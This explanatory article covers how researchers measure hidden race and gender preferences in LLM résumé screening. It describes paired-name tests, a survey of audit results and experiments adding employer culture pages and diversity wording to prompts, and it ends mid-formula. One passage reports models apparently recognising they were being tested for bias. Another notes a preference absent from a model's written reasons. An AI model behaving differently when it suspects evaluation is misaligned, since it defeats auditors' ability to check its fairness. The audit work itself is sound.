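# Diversity statements in AI hiring prompts and hidden preferences by race and gender

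## How a hidden preference in AI hiring is measured

Many employers now screen job applications with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The employer gives the model a job description and an applicant's résumé, and the model answers whether the applicant should get an interview. Employers often add text about themselves, which may include statements about diversity and inclusion. Researchers have begun to ask whether such statements lead a model to favour Black or female applicants even though nobody told it to. This preference would be hard to notice because the model usually assesses one application at a time, and neither the employer nor the applicant learns what the answer would have been for the same résumé under a different name.

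Nobody has good figures on how common the practice is. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeat an estimate, which they qualify with "allegedly", that roughly 90% of employers use AI tools to filter and rank candidates. They also suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use a general-purpose model without customizing it. If so, those employers control little of the system besides the text that goes into the model.

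### What the model reads

The text given to the model starts with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions and background it receives before it sees any individual case. The business that deploys the model, usually called the *operator*, writes the system prompt. In hiring, the operator is either an employer or a vendor of hiring software. The job description and résumé come next, along with an instruction about the form of the answer.

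Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a very plain prompt. In the system prompt, they gave the model the role of an HR manager and required a one-word answer in lowercase, "yes" or "no". A second message contained the firm, job title, location and posting date, followed by the candidate's profile. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a prompt closer to what a real company might write. They first gave the model the role of a screening agent and warned it against discrimination, then provided the job description with a page about company culture, and then the résumé. In some runs they added that only the top 10% of applicants should get through.

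The answer need not be a yes or a no. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six formats on 210 résumés: a yes/no decision, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a rubric with one entry per qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of a whole list. Scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass/fail answers did, while choices between candidates shifted with the order of the résumés. (They found little or no bias by name in the four models they tested, so a hidden preference is not something every audit turns up.)

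Roy and colleagues also observe that a model can receive both the screening rules and the material it evaluates as ordinary language, and has to distinguish them. A human recruiter who reads on the company website that the firm wants "different voices" probably recognises this as public relations. In a prompt, the same sentence appears a few lines from the job requirements, often with nothing to mark it as background.

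### Four ways diversity wording gets into the prompt

The longest kind of diversity text is a company culture page that the operator copies in full into the prompt. Karvonen and Marks took theirs from Meta's careers website in May 2025. Most of it is about moving fast, building good products and being direct with colleagues. A section near the end covers accessibility and engagement, including employee resource groups for people from all backgrounds and the need for many different voices on every team. Nothing on the page tells the model to prefer anyone, but the operator's introduction tells it to keep the company's culture and values "in mind" when it considers the candidate.

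A company value can also take up a single sentence. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, started from a system prompt about hiring the most qualified candidates and added a line telling the model to "uphold our company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by judging everyone fairly and without bias. That sentence does two jobs at once, since it names diversity as a value and also demands neutrality. (Two of their models, Gemini and Mistral, had no training with system prompts, so for those the researchers put everything in the user's message.)

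A study can also vary the job advertisement, which most operators would include anyway. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, each pair sharing a job title. One version used phrases such as "candidates from underrepresented backgrounds welcome". The other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which sociologists have linked to the exclusion of minority and working-class applicants. The models rated how well a job suited a candidate from 1 to 10, which is closer to what a job board does than to what an employer's screening tool does.

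Finally, an operator can explicitly tell the model to prefer one group, for instance by instructing it to choose the woman when two candidates are otherwise equal. Such an instruction raises legal questions, but anybody with access to the prompt can see it. A preference is harder to detect with the culture page, the one-sentence statement of values and the advertisement, because these state only a goal or a sentiment. Whether the model has turned that into a preference can be found only by examining its answers.

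### The paired test

The method for measuring a hidden preference in hiring is older than language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half distinctively Black names, such as Jamal Jones. They chose the names using Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. They estimated that a White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience.

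They typically sent four different résumés to each employer. Sending the same résumé twice under two names might have revealed the experiment, so they relied on random assignment to make the two groups of résumés equal on average. With a language model, each query can start with no memory of the last, so a researcher can submit the same application twice and change only the sign of race or gender, usually the name. This is a *paired test*. The *gap* is the difference between the two versions, in percentage points of interview rate or in points of score.

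Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs through a screening model and gets the following (invented) counts.

| | White-named version accepted | White-named version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Black-named version accepted | 300 | 60 |
| Black-named version rejected | 20 | 620 |

The model accepted 36% of the Black-named applications and 32% of the White-named ones, a gap of 4 percentage points in favour of Black names. In 920 of the 1,000 pairs, the name made no difference to the answer. The whole gap comes from the other 80, called *discordant pairs*, in which the model accepted one version and rejected the other. It accepted only the Black-named version in 60 of these pairs and only the White-named version in 20, so the gap is (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 points.

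Could a split of 60 to 20 be luck? The standard check is *McNemar's test*. If names carried no systematic weight, each discordant pair would be as likely to fall one way as the other, and 80 of them should split somewhere near 40 to 40. Write *b* and *c* for the two counts of discordant pairs. The test statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

where the 1 is a small correction for the fact that counts come in whole numbers. Here it equals (|60 − 20| − 1)² / 80 = 19.0. Chance alone would push the statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and as high as 19.0 fewer than two times in 100,000. The size of the gap does not settle the matter by itself. A split of 240 to 200 also gives 4 points in 1,000 pairs, yet the statistic is then only 3.5, which falls short of the usual threshold.

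Bertrand and Mullainathan made a similar count by advertisement. About 8.4% of the employers favoured the White applicants, 3.5% favoured the Black applicants, and the other 88% treated them equally, in most cases by calling none of them back.

Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs on each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the White-named version in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names (more recent models often favour Black and female names instead). The researchers had turned off the random element in the model's answers, so a fixed bonus for every White name could not have produced the 443 pairs that favoured the Black name. Presumably the particular names, or even a difference of a few characters, can change the decision on borderline applications in either direction, and the evidence of a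 preference is that these changes favoured White names more often.

Names are also an imperfect stand-in for race, as Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged. A reader may miss the signal, and people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their group. Some LLM studies use a more explicit signal. Gerszberg and colleagues attached pronouns to gender-neutral names in one of their two experiments, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated the candidate's race outright. A more explicit signal may well produce a bigger gap, so one should be careful when comparing gap sizes across studies.

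### Separating the text from the model

Suppose the prompt that produced the 4-point gap in the example included a diversity statement. The gap alone doesn't show whether the statement caused it. To find out, the auditor has to delete the statement and run the same 1,000 pairs again. If the gap is still 4 points in favour of Black names, the statement made no difference and the preference came from somewhere else, perhaps from the model's training. If the gap disappears, the statement accounts for all of it. If the gap grows to 6 points, the statement had been reducing the preference.

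The quantity to measure is therefore the *text effect*, which is the gap with the diversity text in the prompt minus the gap without it. If gaps in favour of Black names count as positive, the text effects in these cases are 0, 4 and −2 points.

The 2004 résumé experiment allowed a similar comparison among human employers. Some of the job advertisements described the employer as an "Equal Opportunity Employer", and Bertrand and Mullainathan found that those employers treated Black applicants no better than the others did. Because this compares different employers, it cannot show how any one of them would have behaved without the phrase. An operator can test this on a model in an afternoon by running the same prompt with and without the phrase.

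The two prompts should differ only in the diversity passages. If the auditor compares a bare prompt with one that contains an entire culture page, the second prompt also adds the company's name, its language about high performance and perhaps its location, and any of these might change the gap. Karvonen and Marks found that a demand for only the top 10% of applicants could bring back a gap that had disappeared.

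Text effects are also harder to measure precisely than gaps, because they combine the uncertainty of two measurements. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs, and the discordant pairs split 60 to 20 with the statement and 48 to 32 without it. The gap with the statement is 4 points, which is clearly significant. The gap without it is 1.6 points, which is not significant (McNemar statistic 2.8). The text effect is the difference, 2.4 points. If the two runs are treated as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 5 points, so the auditor could not rule out that the statement had no effect, even though only the first gap is significant. Using the same résumés in both runs can narrow the interval if the analysis matches them up, and so can using many more résumés.

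### What a small preference does to a ranking

A gap of a few points may be minor in a lenient screening tool, but it matters more when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose two groups are equal in size and ability, their scores follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve), and one group then receives a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, that bonus is a fifth of a point. If the top 10% of all applicants are selected, the cut-off is about 1.39 standard deviations above the unfavoured group's average. 11.7% of the favoured group and 8.3% of the other group score above it, so the favoured group takes about 59% of the places.

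The bonus matters more when the employer accepts a smaller share of applicants. If it accepted half of them, the favoured group would take 54% of the places, and if it accepted only the top 1%, that group would take 63%. The percentage-point gap between the groups' acceptance rates may not show this difference. The gap would be about 3.5 points whether the employer accepted 10% or 90% of applicants, but at 90% the favoured group would hold only 51% of the places.

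A small preference could thus do the most damage in rankings, and *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) notes that many real recruitment decisions do rank candidates against each other. But its main analysis scores profiles one at a time, with a ranking of three profiles as a side check. Most studies likewise record yes/no answers or scores, and few record rankings. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks collected yes/no answers, Kitahara and Yamaguchi collected scores, and Gerszberg and colleagues collected both, plus salary offers.

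Castleman and colleagues are among the exceptions. They showed models two equally qualified candidates and, in one version of the test, required them to choose one. An unbiased model should pick each group about half the time. For certain occupations, including software engineering, some models picked Black and female candidates more than half the time. This test is very sensitive, since even a tiny preference can decide every tie. The results are little help in estimating how often such ties occur in a real pool of applicants.

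The test format can reverse the direction of a preference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on anonymised résumés that still carried cultural hints of ethnicity and gender. When models scored the candidates and drew up a shortlist, male résumés ranked above female ones in all four ethnic groups. When models compared candidates directly, they still favoured male résumés in the Chinese and Caucasian groups but favoured female résumés in the Indian and Malay groups.

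Rank measures can also detect changes that other measures miss, though some of these may be noise. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) presents an example audit with 100 base candidates. Shifts in scores and top-group membership stayed within tolerance for every demographic change, but the average change in rank and a measure of ranking quality each produced borderline warnings. One of those warnings was for the neutral baseline, which had no demographic change.

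## Fourteen models tested without any diversity wording

Measuring the effect of diversity text requires a baseline, which is the gap a model shows when the prompt contains no such text. In the widest audit of that baseline, Gao and colleagues gave 14 models from eight developers the same prompt, which didn't mention company values, diversity or discrimination.

The researchers drew 6,007 advertisements for entry-level jobs from a commercial database. They matched the mix of large US firms in a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 companies. For each advertisement, they built four pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. After exclusions, each model had 24,024 race pairs. They also crossed race with gender to make 48,048 pairs that differed in gender, and ran these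 on 13 of the models.

The table gives each gap in percentage points and the group it favoured. "None clear" means that the 95% confidence interval included zero.

| Model | Released | Race gap favours | Gender gap favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White names, 2.12 | men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | none clear | women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | Black names, 0.61 | women, 1.85 |
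| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | Black names, 3.01 | women, 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2024 | none clear | women, 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | Black names, 0.37 | none clear |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | none clear | women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | Black names, 1.04 | women, 2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | Black names, 0.70 | women, 0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | Black names, 0.40 | not reported |
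| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | Black names, 1.04 | women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | none clear | none clear |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | Black names, 0.67 | women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | Black names, 1.60 | women, 0.67 |

(Two of these dates differ from the paper's. It puts Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it, and Llama-3.3-70B in November 2024, a month before Meta released it.)

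GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured White names or men. Its race gap is a little larger than the 1.6 points Kline, Rose and Walters found among human recruiters. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names. The results for two of those nine, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, only just meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they miss a stricter one that accounts for the number of models tested.

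Gaps in percentage points can be misleading when models accept very different shares of applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applications, so few candidates were close enough to its cut-off for a name to change the decision. If each model's underlying judgments follow a bell curve, the bonus for a White name in GPT-3.5-turbo is about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.08 for a Black name in Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama's gap in percentage points is larger. The largest bonus is for women in Claude 3 Haiku, at about 0.18. That model accepted roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men, so the men's acceptance rate was about 79% of the women's. A US rule of thumb flags a selection process when that figure is below 80%.

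A model with no overall gap can still give a different answer when the name changes. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 1,775 race pairs, about 7% of the total. These split almost evenly, with 904 favoring the Black name and 871 the White name, but an applicant in one of those pairs could still have lost an interview because of their name.

GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applications in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the profiles came from the same bank. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Comparisons within each test may still be sound, but a comparison between the model's race and gender gaps is hard to interpret.

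### Subtracting what was already there

Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B favored Black-named applicants by 3 points with no diversity statement in the prompt. If an employer used the model with a statement and an audit found a 3.5-point gap in the same direction, the statement might account for as little as half a point. If an audit found the same gap with GPT-5.4-mini, which had no clear gap without a statement, the statement would account for nearly all of the 3.5 points.

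An audit of only the finished prompt can also miss the effect of a diversity statement. If a statement moved GPT-3.5-turbo by 2 points towards Black names, it would roughly cancel the model's existing preference for White names. The audit would then find almost no gap, even though the statement had changed the outcome for hundreds of applicants in a pool as large as the one Gao and colleagues used.

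An employer has to measure the baseline on its own prompt, because the figures in the table come from one prompt, one set of entry-level jobs and one-word answers. The researchers also switched off the reasoning that GPT-5.4-mini can do before it answers. Karvonen and Marks found that gaps could grow when they added text about a company.

### Did later training cause the shift?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the way developers build models. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Post-training* then uses example answers and ratings of the model's output to turn it into a usable assistant. The researchers suggest that models pick up a preference for White applicants from the pretraining text, that post-training pushed the 2024 models past neutral, and that developers have since become better at stopping at neutral.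 Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found slight preferences for women and non-White candidates. They suspected post-training too, but called the cause unclear.

OpenAI's models fit this account fairly well. They go from a preference for White names in 2023 to a small preference for Black names in 2024 to no clear gap in 2026. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, also had no clear race gap. Other developers' models fit less well. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest preference for Black names. Meta released its two Llama models less than five months apart, but one has a gap of 3.01 points and the other has no clear gap.

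The researchers also argue that race and gender preferences are correlated across models, as one would expect if they had a common cause. The correlation, calculated from their tables, is about 0.31 for the 13 models with both figures, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women and no clear preference by race.

The account relies heavily on a single model from 2023, and other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had it score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Compared with White men of similar background, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. About 35% of applicants would reach a cut-off of 80. Black women would be 1.7 percentage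 points more likely than White men to reach it, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men.

An auditor who compared only Black and White applicants would have missed most of this, because Black women's gains nearly cancel Black men's losses, leaving an overall race gap of only 0.07 points against Black applicants. Gao and colleagues' tables pool men and women in the race test, so a similar split could exist there without being visible. The pattern also extends beyond one old model. The version that An and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covers several models, including GPT-4o, and in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* they summarise it as leading models favouring women and disadvantaging Black men.

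The preprint also includes an early test of employer wording, in which An and colleagues added a real job posting to the prompt for each position, with and without its equal-opportunity statement. The pattern appeared both times, so the statement can't have caused it, though it may have made the gaps somewhat larger or smaller.

*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) tested five older models, including GPT-3.5, by having them write an email telling an applicant the result of an application. The prompt gave a first name and sometimes a job title or a word about qualifications, but it didn't state the result, so the model had to choose one. Across more than two million emails, White applicants were often accepted more often than Hispanic ones, and Hispanic men tended to have the lowest acceptance rates. Black women were above average in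 three of the five models. In GPT-3.5, White men were significantly below average, with an acceptance rate of 25.1% compared with 26.1% overall.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and another that found neither. The 2023 result that starts the supposed trend may therefore depend as much on the task as on the model.

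Wilson and Caliskan (2024) got a much starker result in that period when they had three models rank résumés. The University of Washington (2024), where they did the research, reported significant racial and gender bias in all three. HR Dive reported that across 550 real résumés, the models preferred White people's names in 85% of cases and women's names in 11%, and never put Black men's names ahead of White men's. These figures measure how often one group came out ahead, not by how much, so they can't be compared with a 2-point gap in interview rates. The systems also used *retrieval*, which matches résumés to a job description by the similarity of their text, so the study is weak evidence about how post-training changes a chatbot's hiring decisions.

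*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) provides a better test of the explanation by comparing 20 models post-trained to follow instructions with 9 that had only pretraining. Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. On average, the post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. According to the paper, *alignment*, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developers want, amplifies such preferences. But the post-trained models also selected disabled candidates 6% less often, which would be odd if post-training simply pushed models to favour disadvantaged groups.

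*Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares post-trained models with their own pretrained versions. Post-training raised callbacks for Black and female applicants by roughly 1.1% to 1.5% on average, but a few models produced most of the increase. On race, the outliers were Gemma 3, whose penalty for Black applicants fell from 7.1% to 0.2%, and Granite 4, which went from a 6.5% penalty to a 1.0% preference. Post-training therefore removed a penalty in these two models without adding much of a preference. On gender, Nemotron Nano 3's preference for women rose from 3.3% to 9.8%. Only the shift against older applicants was consistent across models.

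These comparisons make it fairly likely that post-training contributes to the preference in some models. They don't show that developers intended it, or which part of post-training is responsible. Gao and colleagues couldn't examine the role of post-training because they accessed all 14 models through commercial services and tested only the finished versions.

### When the model has to choose

In the main tests so far, the model assessed applicants one at a time. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in scenarios that ranged from promotions to university admissions and loans. The candidates differed in relevant ways, so he swapped the gender labels and ran each pair again. Most models chose women slightly more often when selection benefited the person chosen, but the choices were close to even when it harmed them, as in a layoff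 or an eviction. Ethnicity made no significant difference in most models, and the pooled effect was extremely small.

Removing the explicit gender field reduced the preference for women but did not eliminate it, probably because the names still signalled gender. Removing the ethnicity field eliminated the small pooled effect of ethnicity.

The order of the two candidates mattered much more. Most models tended to choose whoever came first when selection was desirable. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time, but when a man and a woman competed, it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. If men and women held that position equally often, these figures imply that a woman in the preferred position won about 98% of the time and a man in it about 88%. An auditor who always listed the woman first, or always second, would mostly be measuring the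 effect of position. For the same reason, an employer comparing prompts has to run every pair in both orders, with and without the diversity text.

### Models released in 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 12 invented résumés under 40 names and asked for a rating, a yes/no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They did the same for loan applications and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple testing. The yes/no gap in hiring was 0.2 points against Black names, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 points in their favour. Ratings favoured Black names by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

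Vohra and Ravikiran may have found no gap because their study was too weak to detect one. For yes/no hiring decisions, the smallest gap it could reliably detect across the five models was just under half a point. Gao and colleagues had found a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names for Qwen3.5, which both teams tested. If all five models shared a gap of that size, Vohra and Ravikiran should have detected it. However, names change decisions mainly on borderline applications, and their 12 résumés may have included very few of those.

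The models may also have noticed that they were being tested. When the researchers showed them the earlier requests and asked an open question about the purpose of each, the models described 89% of the requests to rank four identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the requests about a single application. When the researchers offered a list of possible purposes, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the fairness test for 96% of the single-application requests and Claude Sonnet 5 for 10%. It is unclear which measure better reflects what influenced the original answers.

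Vohra and Ravikiran took their résumés from *AgentFairBench*, a public benchmark by Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), who did find a small effect with a larger set. Morla and colleagues tested three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B, using names for six combinations of race and gender. Four combinations of model and prompt showed a statistically reliable difference between groups with 24 hiring résumés, but none did with only the original 12. White men's names scored lowest in all four cases, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The Llama result was the smallest, but it agrees with the preference for Black names that Gao and colleagues found in the same model.

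In one of the four cases, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of the applications with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. The difference is large, but it comes from 24 invented résumés and only five names per group. The direction of the differences also varied. Claude Haiku, when told to reason before deciding, gave Black men the lowest scores, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

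The same researchers had first reported a much larger disparity because of a statistical mistake. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores with the gap between two runs of the same application. Six scores will spread further apart than two even if names have no effect, on average about 2.25 times as far when the noise follows a bell curve. Their original ratio was about 2.4, so nearly all of the apparent bias was noise. An auditor testing six groups needs to compare their spread with that of six runs of one unchanged application.

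## Adding Meta's careers page to the prompt, then removing its diversity section

Gao and colleagues' prompt contained no text about the employer's values. In June 2025, Karvonen and Marks reported the effects of adding such text and then removing its diversity section.

They started with 120 real résumés from people in information technology and dropped nine very long ones to save memory. Each résumé appeared in four versions, Black or White and male or female. The versions differed in the name, the pronouns beside it and the email address. For example, the same résumé could appear under Tamika Williams (She/her) and Todd Baker (He/him). The 111 résumés gave 222 race pairs and 222 gender pairs for each prompt.

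Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions telling the model not to let race, gender or similar traits influence its decision. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second said that demographic traits must not affect the decision and ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups as firmly as disfavouring them. The third told the model to look for hidden assumptions, such as an unnecessary job requirement that might exclude protected groups. The fourth was a three-paragraph statement of principle, including a warning that a language model can consistently favour one group even with good intentions. The researchers ran each instruction separately and averaged the results.

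In the simple setting, the prompt contained no company information. In the realistic setting, it began with a statement that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT roles in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle. It then included Meta's culture page, but no detailed job requirements.

The table shows average gaps in percentage points, calculated from the researchers' published results for yes/no answers. Gaps favour Black names and women unless marked otherwise.

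| Model | Race gap, no company text | Race gap, Meta's page | Gender gap, no company text | Gender gap, Meta's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 (men) | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7 (White names) | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
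| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

All seven race gaps were under 2 points without company text. After the researchers added Meta's page, all seven favoured Black names, five of them by more than 6 points. The preference for women was smaller than the preference for Black names in every model. GPT-4o favoured women by about 6 points with the page, but it had already favoured them by 3.8 points without any company text, so the page can account for only about 2 points. Gemma-2 27B hardly changed.

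(The published percentages imply that the three commercial models read all 120 résumés with Meta's page but only 111 without it. Nine extra résumés are very unlikely to explain changes of this size.)

The results behind these averages varied a good deal by instruction. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, Mistral accepted 50.9% of the Black-named applications and 36.0% of the White-named ones. With the instruction that ruled out discrimination in both directions, it accepted 34.2% and 30.2%. An employer would normally use only one of these instructions, so the gap could be about 15 points or 4, depending on which one it chose.

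### Written reasoning and the top 10%

The researchers also asked the models for a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning written out before the answer. Here it was only a sentence or two. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again, but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet. They kept Meta's page in the prompt.

The researchers say the race gap disappeared. This is true of Gemini, whose gap fell from 8.4 points to about 0.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured Black names by roughly 2.5 points, but it has no yes/no result for comparison. GPT-4o still favoured Black names by almost 4 points. Under the researchers' method, the error bars on a gap of that size would exclude zero unless GPT-4o accepted only one application in about a third of the pairs, which is hard to believe of a model that accepted 80% of the applications.

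They then added a demand for selectivity to the prompt, which now said that the company had received more than 200 applications, could interview only 10 people and wanted roughly the top 10% of IT professionals (though 10 out of 200 is 5%). The race gap rose to nearly 8 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 7 in Gemini, but only to 4.6 in GPT-4o. The preference for women reached about 3 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly 8 in the other two.

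None of the three models came close to accepting only 10%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 62% of applications, Gemini 47% and GPT-4o 20%. GPT-4o accepted the fewest applications when given the instruction about hidden assumptions, with 28 of the 222 Black-named applications and 14 of the 222 White-named ones accepted. The gap is only 6 percentage points, but a Black-named applicant was twice as likely to get an interview.

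Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under this demand, so the researchers gave it a milder version with 20 interviews for 200 applicants. It then accepted 39% of the applications and favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, although race and gender never appeared in its written reasons.

All these selectivity results come from prompts that also contained company text. Karvonen and Marks give no figures for the selectivity demand alone, so it is unclear whether a strict employer with no culture page would see the same gap.

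### Deleting the diversity section

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity wording on the company page was the reason it made models favour Black and female candidates. Reading about "people from all backgrounds" next to a warning about discrimination might lead a model to favour groups that have faced discrimination.

To test the idea, the researchers deleted everything from the heading "Accessibility and engagement at Meta" to the end of the page. This removed the employee resource groups, the mentorship programmes and every mention of varied backgrounds or different voices. With the shortened page in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash still preferred Black and female candidates to a similar degree.

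This comparison is the most direct evidence available on whether a culture page's diversity wording produces a hidden preference, and it counts against the idea. It removed only the suspect passages and kept the company and the anti-bias instructions the same. The result also goes against the researchers' own explanation. Adding the whole page had raised the race gap by roughly 5 to 8 points in these three models, while the effect of the diversity section's text appears to be close to zero. An employer who cut that section hoping to make the screening neutral would have kept most of the preference.

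It is harder to say how close to zero the text effect was, because Karvonen and Marks published these results only as a chart. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the precision. It reports paired tests on the same collection of résumés, as well as on loan and university applications, in which between 5% and 20% of pairs were discordant. If the share in Karvonen and Marks's experiment was between 10% and 20%, and the runs with the full and shortened pages were the same size, the text effect for a single model would have a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. Averaging the three models would reduce it to about 2 points.

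The three models had an average race gap of about 8 points with the full page. The diversity section could have contributed a quarter of that gap undetected, but it is unlikely to have contributed most of it.

### What was left in the prompt

The shortened prompt still contained some inclusive language. Meta's principles "Give people a voice", "Serve everyone" and "Promote economic opportunity" all come before the deleted section. They are about Meta's products and users rather than its staff, so they seem unlikely to have caused a hiring preference.

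The anti-bias instructions are a more serious concern, because every run included one. The third instruction suggests that some job requirements may unfairly exclude protected groups, and a model could take this as a reason to be more lenient with those groups. The fourth ends with praise for teams that are "both diverse and excellent". The researchers therefore never tested a prompt without any diversity wording.

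Their detailed results allow a partial check, because the first two instructions don't praise diversity. With Meta's full page, the average race gap across the three commercial models was 6.3 points with the first instruction, 8.3 with the second, 7.5 with the third and 9.7 with the fourth. The second came fairly close to the fourth even though it expressly prohibits favouring disadvantaged groups. Among the four open-weight models, the first instruction had the largest average gap, at 8.8 points, and the fourth had 7.5.

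Without company text, the fourth instruction also had little effect in six of the seven models, where it produced a race gap of less than 1 point. In Mistral, the gap was 5.1 points in favour of Black names. The praise for diverse teams may have affected that model, but it can't explain the general pattern.

However, even the plainest of the four instructions names race and gender. A reminder about discrimination may have little effect in a bare prompt but lead the model to overcorrect once the prompt describes a real employer. Karvonen and Marks's results can't rule this out, because every run with a company page also had an anti-bias instruction. Testing it would take four prompts: the company page with and without its diversity section, each with and without the instruction.

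They also tried culture text from two other companies. With text from Palantir, a defence and data contractor, and a job in Texas, the three commercial models again favoured Black and female candidates. Palantir's text also includes diversity wording. It begins by saying that the company needs people with "a wide range of backgrounds, perspectives, and lived experiences", and later mentions equal opportunity and each applicant's "unique background". The result therefore shows that the preference isn't limited to Meta's page or to West Coast jobs, but not what happens when a company says nothing about diversity.

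General Motors' text is mostly about customers, integrity and urgency, but one short entry, headed "Be Inclusive", encourages diverse views. The published figures cover only open-weight models and prompts that also asked for the top 10% of candidates. The race gap favoured Black names in all four models, by 5.7 points for Mistral, 5.3 for both Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-2 27B, and 2.5 for Gemma-3 27B. The preference for women ranged from 1.6 to 3.5 points.

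Neither company's text consistently produced larger gaps. Mistral's gap was about half as large with General Motors' text as with Meta's, while Gemma-2 27B's was more than twice as large. Some of the difference may come from the top 10% requirement, which the open-weight models' Meta runs didn't include.

### Stronger preference or stricter screening?

Meta's page also made the models much stricter. Mistral accepted 87% of applications without company text and 40% with it. This strictness may also explain the larger gaps, by revealing a preference the models already had. If a model accepts nearly everyone, few applications are close enough to the cut-off for a name to change the decision, so a preference hardly shows. Karvonen and Marks don't discuss this explanation, but it can be tested with their published acceptance rates.

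Suppose a model's judgments of White-named applications follow a bell curve, and a Black name adds a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations. If the model accepts a share *p* of the White-named applications, the gap is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + 0.2) − *p*

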